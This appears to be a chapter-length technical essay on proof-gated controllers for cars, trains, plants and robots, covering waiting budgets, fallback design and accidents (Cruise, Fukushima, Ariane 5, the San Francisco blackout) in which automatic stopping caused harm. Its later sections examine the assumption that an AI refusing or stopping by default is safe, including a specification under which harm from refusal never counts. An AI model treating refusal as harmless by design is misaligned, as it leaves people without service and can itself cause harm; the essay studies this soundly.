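*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) turns this calculation into a general method. Its motivating example is a car under adaptive cruise control. A new certificate takes 20 milliseconds to compute and verify, but the current one expires in 19. Software that records a certificate only as valid or invalid cannot detect the problem, because the certificate is still valid when the computation starts. Simulating the car's motion briefly ahead would reveal it, but that takes processor time and requires a model of the car at run time. Malik does the physics in advance, so the device only has to evaluate a formula for how many seconds of validity are left.

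He writes this quantity as Φ(x), where x is the machine's state, and requires two things of it:

- If Φ(x) ≥ 0, the state x is safe.
- Φ(x(t + s)) ≥ Φ(x(t)) − s, as long as the certificate remains valid.

The second condition means that the remaining validity, Φ, falls by at most one second per second. If Φ is 1.4 seconds now, the machine will stay safe under its present controller for at least 1.4 seconds. It may stay safe for longer, and Φ can rise, for instance when the vehicle ahead speeds up.

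To construct Φ, an engineer starts with a safety margin h, such as the distance beyond some minimum gap, and finds the fastest rate α(h) at which that margin can shrink. Then

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from the smallest permitted margin up to the present one

When the rate is constant, the integral is just the margin divided by the rate. The car with 40 m clear has a margin of 21.25 m that shrinks at 15 m/s, which again gives 1.4 seconds. If several certificates apply at once, the smallest value of Φ counts. Key expiry also limits the budget, so if the car's signing key expires in one second, its budget is one second however much road is clear.

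The device then compares Φ with three thresholds. L is the longest time from requesting a new certificate to switching to it, including computation, communication, verification and handover. Δ is the interval between the device's own checks.

| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Request a new certificate | Φ has fallen to L + 2Δ or less |
| Accept it | It passes verification and has more than Δ of validity left, by a margin the designer sets |
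| Start the fallback | Φ has fallen to Δ or less |

Because the device checks only at intervals, it may detect up to Δ late that Φ has crossed the first threshold. The old certificate then still has more than L + Δ left, so if the new one arrives on time, more than Δ remains on the old one. In the motivating case, with a check every 5 milliseconds, the device would send its request when 30 milliseconds remained. The acceptance threshold excludes certificates that could expire before the next check.

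For the car, Δ is 0.1 seconds, and suppose L is 0.3 seconds. The car must then send a request once 0.5 seconds or less remain, which first happens at the check 1.0 seconds after the last certificate. An answer within 0.3 seconds arrives with at least 0.12 seconds left, just above the limit. If no answer arrives, the check at 1.4 seconds finds 0.02 seconds left and the car brakes, at the fourteenth missed certificate as before. Asking this late leaves time for only one attempt. Three attempts in a row would need a threshold of 3L + 2Δ, or 1.1 seconds, so it is safer to keep asking from the start.

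The fallback also has to work from wherever the device may switch to it. Malik states this as a condition on sets:

{x : 0 < Φ(x) ≤ Δ} ⊆ D_stop

Here D_stop is the region in which the stopping controller keeps the machine safe forever. Engineers must verify this in advance, just as they must prove that a backup exists. At 15 m/s, the car may have between 18.75 and 20.25 m of clear road left when it switches. It can stop within any of these distances on a dry road, but on the wet road it needs 37.5 m, so a budget calculated for dry asphalt would delay braking until it was too late.

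Under these conditions, Malik proves that the machine stays safe indefinitely. He assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous, but real brakes take time to act. If the car's brakes take 0.2 seconds, its budget drops to 1.2 seconds and it must brake at the twelfth missed certificate. He also assumes that L is finite, so the designer of a proof-gated device would have to put a time limit on the proof search. The device stays safe even if the prover exceeds that limit, because the device starts its fallback whenever Φ gets too low.

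Malik acknowledges that his algorithm guarantees safety but not that a new certificate will ever arrive. If candidates are late or fail verification, the old certificate runs out and the fallback begins. The fallback is final, because the program leaves its main loop and considers no further certificates. A proof-gated car would need a way to resume after the fallback, because otherwise a radio outage of a second and a half would end its journey.

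### The braking benchmark

Malik tested the method on a simulated car that follows another one. The follower can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². It must stay at least 3 m behind, and Malik adds 0.5 m for measurement error and 2.05 m for reaction and braking, which makes 5.55 m. The margin h is whatever gap remains beyond that. In the worst case the leader brakes fully while the follower is still accelerating, so the closing speed rises by 8 m/s every second. The integral then gives

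Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4) / 8

With a margin of 3 m, the certificate has 0.5 seconds left, and with 15 m it has 1.5 seconds. The time grows more slowly than the margin because the formula allows for higher closing speeds when the cars are further apart.

The benchmark compared five rules for deciding when to compute a new control action. Two waited until the gap had shrunk to a fixed distance (3 m or 5.55 m), and both broke the safety limit in every setting, with margins as low as −12.45 m. Requesting updates at regular intervals was safe but caused up to 625 unnecessary computations in a run. Malik's rule and a rule that simulated the car's motion ahead were both safe, with the same smallest margin of 0.44 m. The simulation took 121 microseconds per check on a small ARM processor, while evaluating Φ took 2 microseconds.

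These results support the timing rule more than the fallback. Malik's method requested new control actions in only two of the settings, three times in one and eight in the other, and it never had to fall back. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about late or rejected certificates. The scheme closely resembles a proof-gated device, since a new controller takes over only after its certificate passes verification. The main difference is that Malik's certificates come from formulas derived in advance, while a proof-gated device may need a new proof each time, and the time that takes is harder to predict.

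### What to send the actuators while waiting

The calculation so far is for a car that holds its speed while it waits. Its actuators need some command during that time, and engineers who control machines over unreliable networks have studied three options: holding the last command, using a zero command, or playing out a stored sequence of commands.

Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the first two options. In his model, a remote controller sends commands to a linear machine over a network that loses each one independently with a fixed probability. He measured performance by a weighted sum of the machine's squared deviations from its target and the squared commands that reach it. For each option, he derived the controller that minimizes this sum and the minimum it achieves. Neither option is always better, even for a machine with a single state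 variable. Which is better depends on how often commands are lost and on the weights in the sum.

Holding the last command makes intuitive sense while a machine is still on its way to its target, because the right command is usually close to the previous one. Once the machine has settled, the right command is close to zero, which favours sending zero. According to Schenato, researchers had often chosen zero simply because it made the equations easier. Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola (2019) write in *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* that zero does better when losses are frequent or when control effort is only lightly penalised. With a light penalty, the controller tends to make large corrections, and repeating a large correction can easily overshoot.

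A car that stops receiving certificates can leave its lane whether it sets its steering to zero or holds the last angle. Suppose certificates stop just as the car enters a bend with a radius of 100 m. With zero steering, it goes straight and after 1.4 seconds is about 2.2 m off course, probably out of its lane. If it holds its steering angle, it stays in its lane until the bend ends, then turns off the road on the inside.

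A stored sequence of commands can follow the bend and then straighten out. Schenato describes a controller that sends a window of future commands along with the current one. When a message is lost, the actuator uses the command planned for that moment in the last message it received. This takes more computing power and bandwidth than holding the last command or setting it to zero. The added demand matters less in a proof-gated device, which has to store a certified backup anyway.

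The choice also changes the budget itself. Suppose the car at 15 m/s with 40 m clear does one of the following until it has to brake fully:

| Acceleration while waiting | Time until full braking | Speed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a last command of +2 m/s² | 1.0 s | 17.0 m/s |
| Zero, so that speed stays constant | 1.4 s | 15.0 m/s |
| Play a stored command of −2 m/s² | 2.6 s | 9.9 m/s |

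Slowing gently nearly doubles the time available for a new certificate, and any hard braking that follows starts from a much lower speed. Gentle slowing is a good default for a road vehicle but a poor one for an aircraft close to its stalling speed.

The last certificate has to cover whichever option the designer picks. A certificate that approves an acceleration for 0.1 seconds does not approve it for a full second, so a gate that held the last command after 0.1 seconds would be executing an uncertified command. Schenato also measures performance as an average over many possible runs, and a good average does not rule out a collision in one of them.

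### How many missed updates a control loop tolerates

No single limit on missed updates applies to every device. A car on a clear road can wait for a certificate because continuing does not in itself make it unsafe. A balancing robot starts to fall as soon as corrections stop, so the number of updates it can miss depends on how stable it is. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) explains that a control loop may become unstable if it misses deadlines too often or too many times in a row, and that the limit depends on the control law, the machine's dynamics and the interval between updates.

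For random losses, Schenato's analysis includes an exact limit when the actuator uses zero. Suppose that an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor a in each interval, and that this is the machine's only unstable motion. A loss then multiplies the squared deviation by a², and no linear controller can keep its average bounded once the probability of a loss reaches

1/a²

The pole from the discussion of walking robots has its mass at a height of 1 m. If its controller sends a command every 20 milliseconds, a is about 1.065 and the limit is 88%. With a command every 100 milliseconds, a is about 1.37 and the limit drops to 53%. A prover that delivers ten certificates a second may be fast enough for a car on an open road but leave a balancing machine with little tolerance for losses.

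Experiments confirm that balancing can survive heavy message losses. *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks with Mode Changes* (2019) describes a real pendulum controlled by radio, with updates every 20 milliseconds. The experimenters deliberately dropped 15%, 45% and 75% of messages in separate runs. Control got worse as losses increased, but the paper reports that the pendulum could be stabilised even at 75%. If losses at that rate were independent, a run of 20 or more lost messages, lasting at least 0.4 seconds, would have occurred about twice a minute.

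The researchers also tested bursts of losses, and their effect depended heavily on the pendulum's position and the last command before the burst. After a burst, the controller applied its maximum of 10 volts, and the pendulum usually took one to two seconds to leave its critical state. The 1 m pole shows why the starting position matters. If its controller can recover from a lean of up to 10°, a pole starting at rest with a lean of 1° takes 0.96 seconds to reach that limit. The controller can therefore miss 47 updates in a row, compared with only 21 when the pole starts at 5°.

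A limit on consecutive misses is therefore not enough for such a machine, because a second interruption may begin before it has recovered from the first. Engineers use weakly hard constraints, which *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) describes as limits on the number of missed deadlines in a given number of consecutive periods. For example, if at least 7 of any 10 consecutive updates must succeed, the machine can miss up to three in a row and 30% overall. A rule that forbids only four misses in a row allows the same longest gap, but the machine could then repeat a pattern of three misses and one success, missing 75% of its updates.

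To check a rule of this kind, researchers draw a graph of every permitted pattern of hits and misses and calculate the fastest growth in deviations that any path can cause. If deviations shrink along every path, the loop is stable. *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) extends the approach to nonlinear machines and ranks the rules by strictness. Every sequence that satisfies the 7-in-10 rule also satisfies the rule against four misses in a row, so a stability proof for the second rule also covers the first.

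A limit on consecutive misses could be enough for a proof-gated car if each new certificate restored its 40 m of clear road. A walking robot would need a weakly hard constraint, and its designer would have to check the whole pattern of failures. The timing problem in these studies is close to that of a proof-gated device, but their results are probably too optimistic for one. Radio losses don't depend on what a message contains, whereas a prover is more likely to fail when the machine is near a safety limit, which is also when the waiting budget is smallest.

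### The contact timer on trains

European trains already have a limit on how long they can wait for a message. On many lines equipped with the European Train Control System, a computer called the radio block centre sends trains their movement authorities by radio. The national setting T_NVCONTACT determines how long a train may go without a safe message from that centre before it reacts, as ERA's *T_NVCONTACT* explains. ERA's *Technical Annex of the RINF Application Guide* (2025) specifies the value as a whole number of seconds, with 255 meaning infinity.

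A second setting, M_NVCONTACT, determines the reaction when the time runs out. The annex lists three options: a train trip, which applies the emergency brakes; the service brake, which is used for ordinary stops; and no reaction.

Germany allows a wait of 40 seconds, after which the train's service brakes apply automatically, according to *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022), an overview from DB Netz, which then ran most of the country's rail network. In 40 seconds a train travels about 1.8 km at 160 km/h and 3.3 km at 300 km/h.

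A train can wait this long because its movement authority, including the speed supervision, remains in force and protects it from the hazards known when the authority was issued. While contact is lost, however, the centre cannot shorten the authority or order an emergency stop. The timer limits how long the train can be out of reach of such a message.

A proof-gated device could separate the two in the same way. Its physical budget would depend on speed and clear road, as Malik's does, while a fixed timer would limit how long it could run without hearing from whoever can withdraw its permission. A fixed timer is easier to inspect and easier for manufacturers to agree on, but it would be a poor substitute for the physical budget because its single setting would have to suit the worst conditions. A timer safe for the car at 20 m/s with 40 m clear would make it brake after 0.3 seconds, even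 at 10 m/s, when it could wait 3.2 seconds.

The German table also specifies that the time runs from when the centre created the last message the train received, so a message that spent five seconds in transit leaves the train 35 seconds. A device that counted from a certificate's arrival would overestimate its remaining time by the length of the delay. If the sensor data behind the car's certificate was 0.3 seconds old when the certificate arrived, the car could wait 1.1 seconds instead of 1.4.

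### Time from fault to harm in cars and plants

Safety standards for cars and industrial plants define a related interval between a fault and the resulting harm. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, this is the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The vehicle has to detect the fault and reach either a safe state or a temporary emergency mode within that time.

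IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in process plants such as refineries, uses the term "process safety time" for the time between a failure in the process or its ordinary control system and the hazardous event, assuming the safety system does nothing.

Both intervals are longer than the waiting budget because they have to cover the response as well as the wait. If the car with 40 m clear never brakes, it reaches the end of the clear road after 40/15 ≈ 2.7 seconds. Subtracting the full 2.5 seconds of braking from that would leave only 0.2 seconds of waiting, which is safe but much shorter than necessary. The car can wait 1.4 seconds, because it slows down once it starts to brake and so takes longer to reach the end of the clear road.

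The standards also assume that the interval begins with a fault, which should be rare. But missing certificates may be common, and a device that regularly used its whole time budget would have none left if a brake or sensor failed during the wait. The designer should therefore reserve part of the budget.

A controller in a plant can sometimes wait far longer. Suppose a vessel is 30 °C below its temperature limit and heating by 2 °C a minute, so its process safety time is 15 minutes. If the emergency cooling takes 3 minutes to stop the rise, the controller can wait up to 12 minutes for a certificate. Many plant engineers want the whole response to finish within half the process safety time, which would leave 4.5 minutes. That is still long enough to restart the prover, try a different search method or ask a human operator, none of which is likely to work in the car's 1.4 seconds.

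## When stopping mid-task does the harm

When the waiting budget runs out, the device starts its fallback, which in most designs ends in a stop or a shutdown. The argument for refusing by default assumes that stopping leaves the machine safe, or able to become safe. In three well-documented accidents, a protective response worked as programmed and still caused harm or made it worse. None of the machines needed a certificate, but each reacted automatically to a sign of trouble, as a proof gate does. These cases help explain how protective responses fail, but not how often, because uneventful stops rarely lead to inquiries.

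### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the car hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

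The second movement was a safety measure. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either staying put or pulling over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A real collision triggered the movement in this case, but the software wrongly located it at the side of the car. The software located impacts using its record of nearby objects from the moment before. At that moment, the lidar sensors supplying the record detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

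The software would have chosen an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it chose a stop in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software had also stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not change what the car did after the collision, because the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car or in front of its wheels, and that assumption was wrong.

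A different safeguard ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the movement, so one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. At 5.8 seconds the software registered this as a fault, and the car came to rest 3 seconds later. The safety researcher Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, having stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic. He suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis may have pushed the designers towards moving quickly. Waiting would probably have added little risk. In the earlier invented example, a car stopped in a motorway lane had a 1 in 1,000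 chance of being hit in any minute. Even at that rate, a ten-second wait adds a risk of about 1 in 6,000.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the car would have stayed where it was with the update. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts five collisions with pedestrians among 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, so the company had few real cases showing how its software behaved after a car hit someone.

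A proof gate would not necessarily have prevented the dragging. Any backup the car had stored before the impact would have lost its guarantee, because its proof assumed no collision. The car would have needed a new certificate to pull over, and if that certificate relied on the same record of nearby objects, the gate would have accepted it. The gate would have helped only if its safety rule required evidence that the space under the car and in front of its wheels was empty. The lidar could not have supplied that evidence, so the car would have stayed still. That would have been the right response here, because the harm came from a fallback that tried to pull over after the car had stopped.

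### The cooling valves at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had two isolation condensers, A and B, which could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back down by gravity. Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. If a pipe broke, radioactive steam could escape through it, so a detection circuit could signal the valves to close. The designers made this circuit fail-closed, so if it lost its direct-current (DC) power, it sent the same signal as for a broken pipe.

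On 11 March 2011, about 50 minutes after a major earthquake had shut down Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, a tsunami flooded the plant's power supplies. The detection circuit lost power, and the programmed response was to isolate the condensers that cooled the reactor. This was reasonable if the reactor had another means of cooling, but the flood had disabled most of the alternatives too. An hour after shutdown, the reactor was still producing at least 1% of its full thermal power of 1,380 MW, or about 14 MW, which is enough to boil away more than 30 tonnes of water an hour. The reactor overheated and its core melted.

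A power failure had already produced misleading signals that afternoon. According to an IAEA timeline, after the earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, the main steam valves closed as designed and alarms indicated a broken steam pipe. Japan's nuclear regulator later attributed the alarms to the power failure.

A closing signal can move a motor-driven valve only while the motor has power. The condenser valves inside the containment ran on alternating current (AC) and those outside on direct current (DC), so their final positions depended on the order in which the flood cut the supplies. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, reports that the AC valves could have closed if their power lasted longer than the detection circuit's, but the Authority could not confirm that this happened. The table combines its estimates with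 what is known about the operators' actions.

| Valves | Location | Position after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 2A and 2B | Outside the containment | Closed |
| 3A and 3B | Outside the containment | Closed; operators had used them to stop the condensers before the flood |
| 1B and 4B | Inside the containment | Open |
| 1A and 4A | Inside the containment | Disputed |

The dispute over 1A and 4A matters because only condenser A had been in use shortly before the flood. The plant's operator, TEPCO, inferred in 2011 that these valves had not closed fully from the later loss of water in condenser A's tank, apparently by boiling. The government's investigation committee thought they were open only slightly and let through too little steam for proper cooling. A commission set up by Japan's parliament denied that their fail-safe closure explained why condenser A did not respond to the operators. The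 Nuclear Regulation Authority left the valves' positions unresolved in 2014. The Science Council of Japan (2017) judged that the isolation valves had closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

Some DC power came back that evening, and indicator lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. TEPCO's *Status of heat removal in the isolation condenser at Unit-1* reports that an operator tried to open them at 18:18 and saw steam coming from the building. Seven minutes later, according to Modern Power Systems, the operator closed 3A again. The steam had stopped, suggesting that the inner valves were shut, and the tank might have been low on water.

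The fail-closed rule was therefore only part of the cause. Operators had paused condenser A just before the tsunami arrived, so its cooling path was already shut. Without power, they could not have reopened valve 3A from the control room even if every other valve had stayed open. The automatic closure made recovery harder by shutting at least one more valve on the same path, and perhaps others inside the containment. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the system "fail-dangerous". The term is fair for a power failure, although the same design would have protected people if a pipe had really broken.

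This rule closely resembles a gate that treats a missing certificate as proof of danger. Let p be the probability that a pipe has broken, given that the circuit has lost power. Let R be the harm from leaving a broken pipe open and C the harm from losing a working condenser. Closing the valves is the better choice if

pR > (1 − p)C

While the reactor has other working pumps, C is small and closing makes sense. In a total power failure, C includes a meltdown. If p were 1%, closing would be justified only if an open broken pipe were more than 99 times as bad as losing the condenser. A fixed response cannot be right in both situations, so a plant controller that lost its certificates would need to check which other cooling systems were working before it closed anything.

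### Ariane 5's shutdown rule

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, measured its orientation and movement. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a routine for aligning the units before launch was still running in flight, although it no longer served any purpose. The routine tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, on which the number had stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit.

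The resulting software error triggered a shutdown, because the specification required a unit that detected any such error to report a failure, save the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The designers had assumed that errors would come from random hardware faults, which would be unlikely to affect both units at once. After the shutdown, the main computer interpreted the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

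The board criticised the shutdown rule separately from the faulty conversion. "It was the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal", it wrote. A unit could not restart in flight because working out the rocket's orientation again would have been too difficult. Both units were otherwise healthy, and the board thought they could have continued to supply their best estimates. It recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". It also rejected the assumption that software is correct until it is shown to be faulty.

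Best-effort data can also be dangerous if the receiver treats it as fully reliable. The main computer on Ariane 5 steered by numbers that were not measurements. A malfunctioning sensor should mark its output as unreliable, and the receiving software should adjust for this, for instance by giving the data less weight or making gentler corrections.

This case resembles a proof-gated device less closely than the Fukushima case does, because the units supplied information rather than permission. But a designer might easily copy the rule that any error should shut a unit down. If a certificate causes an overflow in the checker, the checker should refuse that certificate and leave the sensors, the position estimate and the backup controller running, because the fallback needs all of them.

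### Trains that keep going through tunnels

Japan's national railway learned from a similar mistake. In the early 1970s, its rules required crews to stop at once if their train caught fire. On 6 November 1972, a dining car caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 km long. The crew stopped and tried to uncouple the burning car, but then the overhead line lost power and the train could not leave. Thirty people died. Three years earlier, the crew of another burning train had broken the rule by driving out of the same tunnel before putting out the fire, and the railway had disciplined them. After the 1972 fire, the railway ran tests with burning trains and changed the rule so that crews would drive out of a tunnel before stopping.

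Passengers can also stop a train in the wrong place. On many older trains, pulling the emergency handle applied the brakes directly, wherever the train was. On newer European trains, the alarm first alerts the driver. If the driver does not acknowledge it within about ten seconds, the train brakes automatically. The driver can override the braking at any time and continue to a station or out of a tunnel. The alarm still applies the brakes immediately while the train is leaving a platform, because somebody may be caught in a door and the platform is a good place to stop.

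The override would be of little use if the fire disabled the train first. European rules therefore require passenger trains to be able to keep running at 80 km/h with a fire on board for at least 4 minutes (about 5 km), or 15 minutes (about 20 km) if they use the longest tunnels.

A passenger alarm differs from a missing certificate because it signals a possible danger and a driver is there to judge it. A proof-gated train without a driver would need a certificate before it entered the tunnel. Like the car's certificate at the level crossing, it would have to cover the whole passage and a stop beyond it. For a 5 km tunnel at 80 km/h, the passage takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds. Without the certificate, the train would wait outside in the open air.

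### Five kinds of stopping hazard

Stopping can do harm in at least five ways, and each makes a different demand on the fallback.

| Hazard | Example | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy | A crane stops with a load in the air | Lower, cool or vent before shutting down |
| Half-finished transfer or cut | A surgical robot stops with a blood vessel partly cut | Finish the step or reverse it |
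| Bad place to stop | A train halts in a smoke-filled tunnel | Continue to an acceptable place |
| Loss of a protective function | A valve closes and cuts off a reactor's cooling | Keep that function running |
| Second manoeuvre based on a wrong picture | A car pulls over with a person underneath | Hold still until new evidence arrives |

Stored energy can build up during the stop itself. Suppose that a chemical reactor contains 2,000 kg of liquid, and that a pump adds 20 kg of a reagent each minute. Each kilogram releases 1 MJ of heat when it reacts, and heating a kilogram of the mixture by 1 °C takes 2 kJ. (These figures are invented.) If the controller refuses the command to stir but leaves the pump running, 200 kg of unmixed reagent collects in ten minutes. When the stirrer starts again, that reagent can react almost at once and heat the mixture by

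200,000 / (2,200 × 2) ≈ 45 °C

The controller should instead stop the pump and keep stirring. A gate that checks each command separately might block the wrong one, so the safety rule has to cover the pump and the stirrer together.

A half-finished task causes a different problem. Gao and colleagues point out that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. Consider a robot that lifts a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Suppose that for the middle 10 seconds it has nowhere to put the patient down, and that it needs a new certificate every 0.1 seconds. If each certificate has an independent 99% chance of arriving, the chance that all 100 arrive is

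0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The robot would therefore face at least one gap in 63% of transfers while holding the patient in the air. It could continue a certified plan through a short gap, but a long one would leave the patient suspended. As with the tunnel, the remedy is for the robot to obtain a single certificate for the whole 10 seconds before it begins to lift, so that the patient is still in bed if the proof fails.

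Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous, but moving after a collision can be too, because the car's model of its surroundings may be wrong. The cause of the fallback can help decide whether the car should move. If a certificate is merely late, nothing has contradicted the model, and a certified plan to pull over is still valid. If the car has hit something its model predicted it would not hit, the model is wrong in at least one respect. The car should then stay where it is until new sensor data or a person has established what happened, unless staying is clearly more dangerous than moving, as it would be on a railway line.

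### Harm compared with doing nothing

A safety rule can overlook all of these hazards if it treats refusal as harmless by definition. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Without this condition, an AI that manages a power grid might break its specification whenever a customer had an unrelated heart attack.

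Write H(a) = 1 if harm follows from action a, and H(a) = 0 if it does not. Let a₀ stand for doing nothing. The specification then counts harm from an action a only if

H(a) = 1 and H(a₀) = 0

If refusing a command is the same as doing nothing, then a = a₀ and the two conditions contradict each other, so harm from a refusal never counts.

Doing nothing has a fairly clear meaning for a chatbot, but for a car at 15 m/s it could mean coasting, holding the last command, braking to a stop, or never having set out. The choice changes which accidents count. Two earlier cases, slightly altered, illustrate this. In case A, the gate blocks every command, including braking, and the car rolls into a parked lorry. In case B, the road ahead is clear, but the car brakes hard because a certificate is late, and the driver behind runs into it.

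| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Case A: rolls into the lorry | Case B: hit from behind while braking |
|---|---|---|
| Coasting with no command | Not counted | Counted |
| Holding the last command | Not counted | Counted |
| Braking hard to a stop | Counted | Not counted |
| Never having set out | Counted | Counted |

Only the last definition covers both accidents, but it is far too broad. The car would also be held responsible for a crash in which another driver ran a red light, because the crash would not have happened if the car had stayed at home. The definition is even less useful for a controller that takes over a plant already in operation, because a reactor that has been running for a year will produce decay heat whether or not anyone switches the controller on.

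The three accidents depend just as much on how "doing nothing" is defined. The specification counts the harm done when the Cruise car dragged the woman if doing nothing means staying put, but not if it means carrying out the programmed response to a collision. At Fukushima, doing nothing could mean either leaving the condenser valves as they were or letting the detection circuit close them. On Ariane 5, the reference units were programmed to shut down as their way of doing nothing further.

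A specification for a proof-gated device can avoid this in two steps. First, it can define doing nothing as a sequence of commands for each state of the machine, such as "brake at 4 m/s² and stay in lane" or "keep the cooling valves open". Then it can set an absolute limit on the harm this sequence may cause, without comparing it with anything else. Case B would count against that limit, and case A would count because the car failed to brake as specified. The comparison with doing nothing would apply only to the AI's own commands, for which Dalrymple's condition still makes sense.

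## Many devices falling back at the same time

The argument for refusing by default also assumes that refusals are rare and happen one at a time, but devices that rarely refuse can still all refuse at once if they share a point of failure. Suppose a city has 1,000 proof-gated cars, and each is stopped for lack of a certificate 0.1% of the time. If the causes are independent, an average of one car is stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stopped at once is about 1 in 9 million. If all the cars instead depend on a single server that is down 0.1% of the time, they all stop together for almost nine hours a year. Each car is stopped for as long as before, so testing cars one at a time would not reveal the difference.

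### What a fleet has in common

| Shared by the devices | How they lose certificates together | What limits the number affected |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | It crashes, or gets more requests than it can answer | Several provers, each serving part of the fleet |
| Network | A power cut silences the radio masts in a district | A second network with its own power supply |
| Signing key | It expires everywhere in the same second | Different expiry times |
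| Safety rule | An update contains a mistake, so every certificate fails the check | Releasing the update to a few devices first |
| Surroundings | Snow, floods or dark traffic signals make commands hard to prove across a city | A certified plan for that condition, stored in advance |

Shared surroundings are the hardest cause of simultaneous fallback to engineer away, because the same snow will hamper ten separate provers. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how several driverless cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather in 2024, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

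One stopped car is usually a nuisance, because everyone else can go round it. Suppose that a city has 1,000 junctions and that an ambulance can choose between three separate routes, each through 20 junctions. A single stopped car can obstruct only one of the routes. If 100 cars stop at random junctions, the chance that a given route has none of them is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

and the chance that at least one of the three routes is clear is about 35%. Many stopped cars would leave room to pass, so the real odds would be better, but they would still fall steeply as the number of cars rose. Recovery slows down too. Ten tow trucks that need half an hour per car can remove one car in half an hour, but they need five hours for 100.

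### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to utility figures reported by Smart Cities Dive. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, told California's utilities regulator that it had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026).

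Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But from about 5 pm, requests came in much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

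The comparison with a proof-gated device is loose, because the staff were confirming a judgement rather than checking a proof. The car can also reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The queueing problem is the same, however. Each car needs an answer from a shared service before it continues, the service can give only a limited number of answers per minute, and a single event makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. The wait depends on how fast requests arrive and how fast the service answers them, whether the answers come from people or provers.

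Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. That is about two stops per car, so accounts of more than 1,500 stalled cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. Even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals crossed.

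That was still enough to hinder the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. City records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

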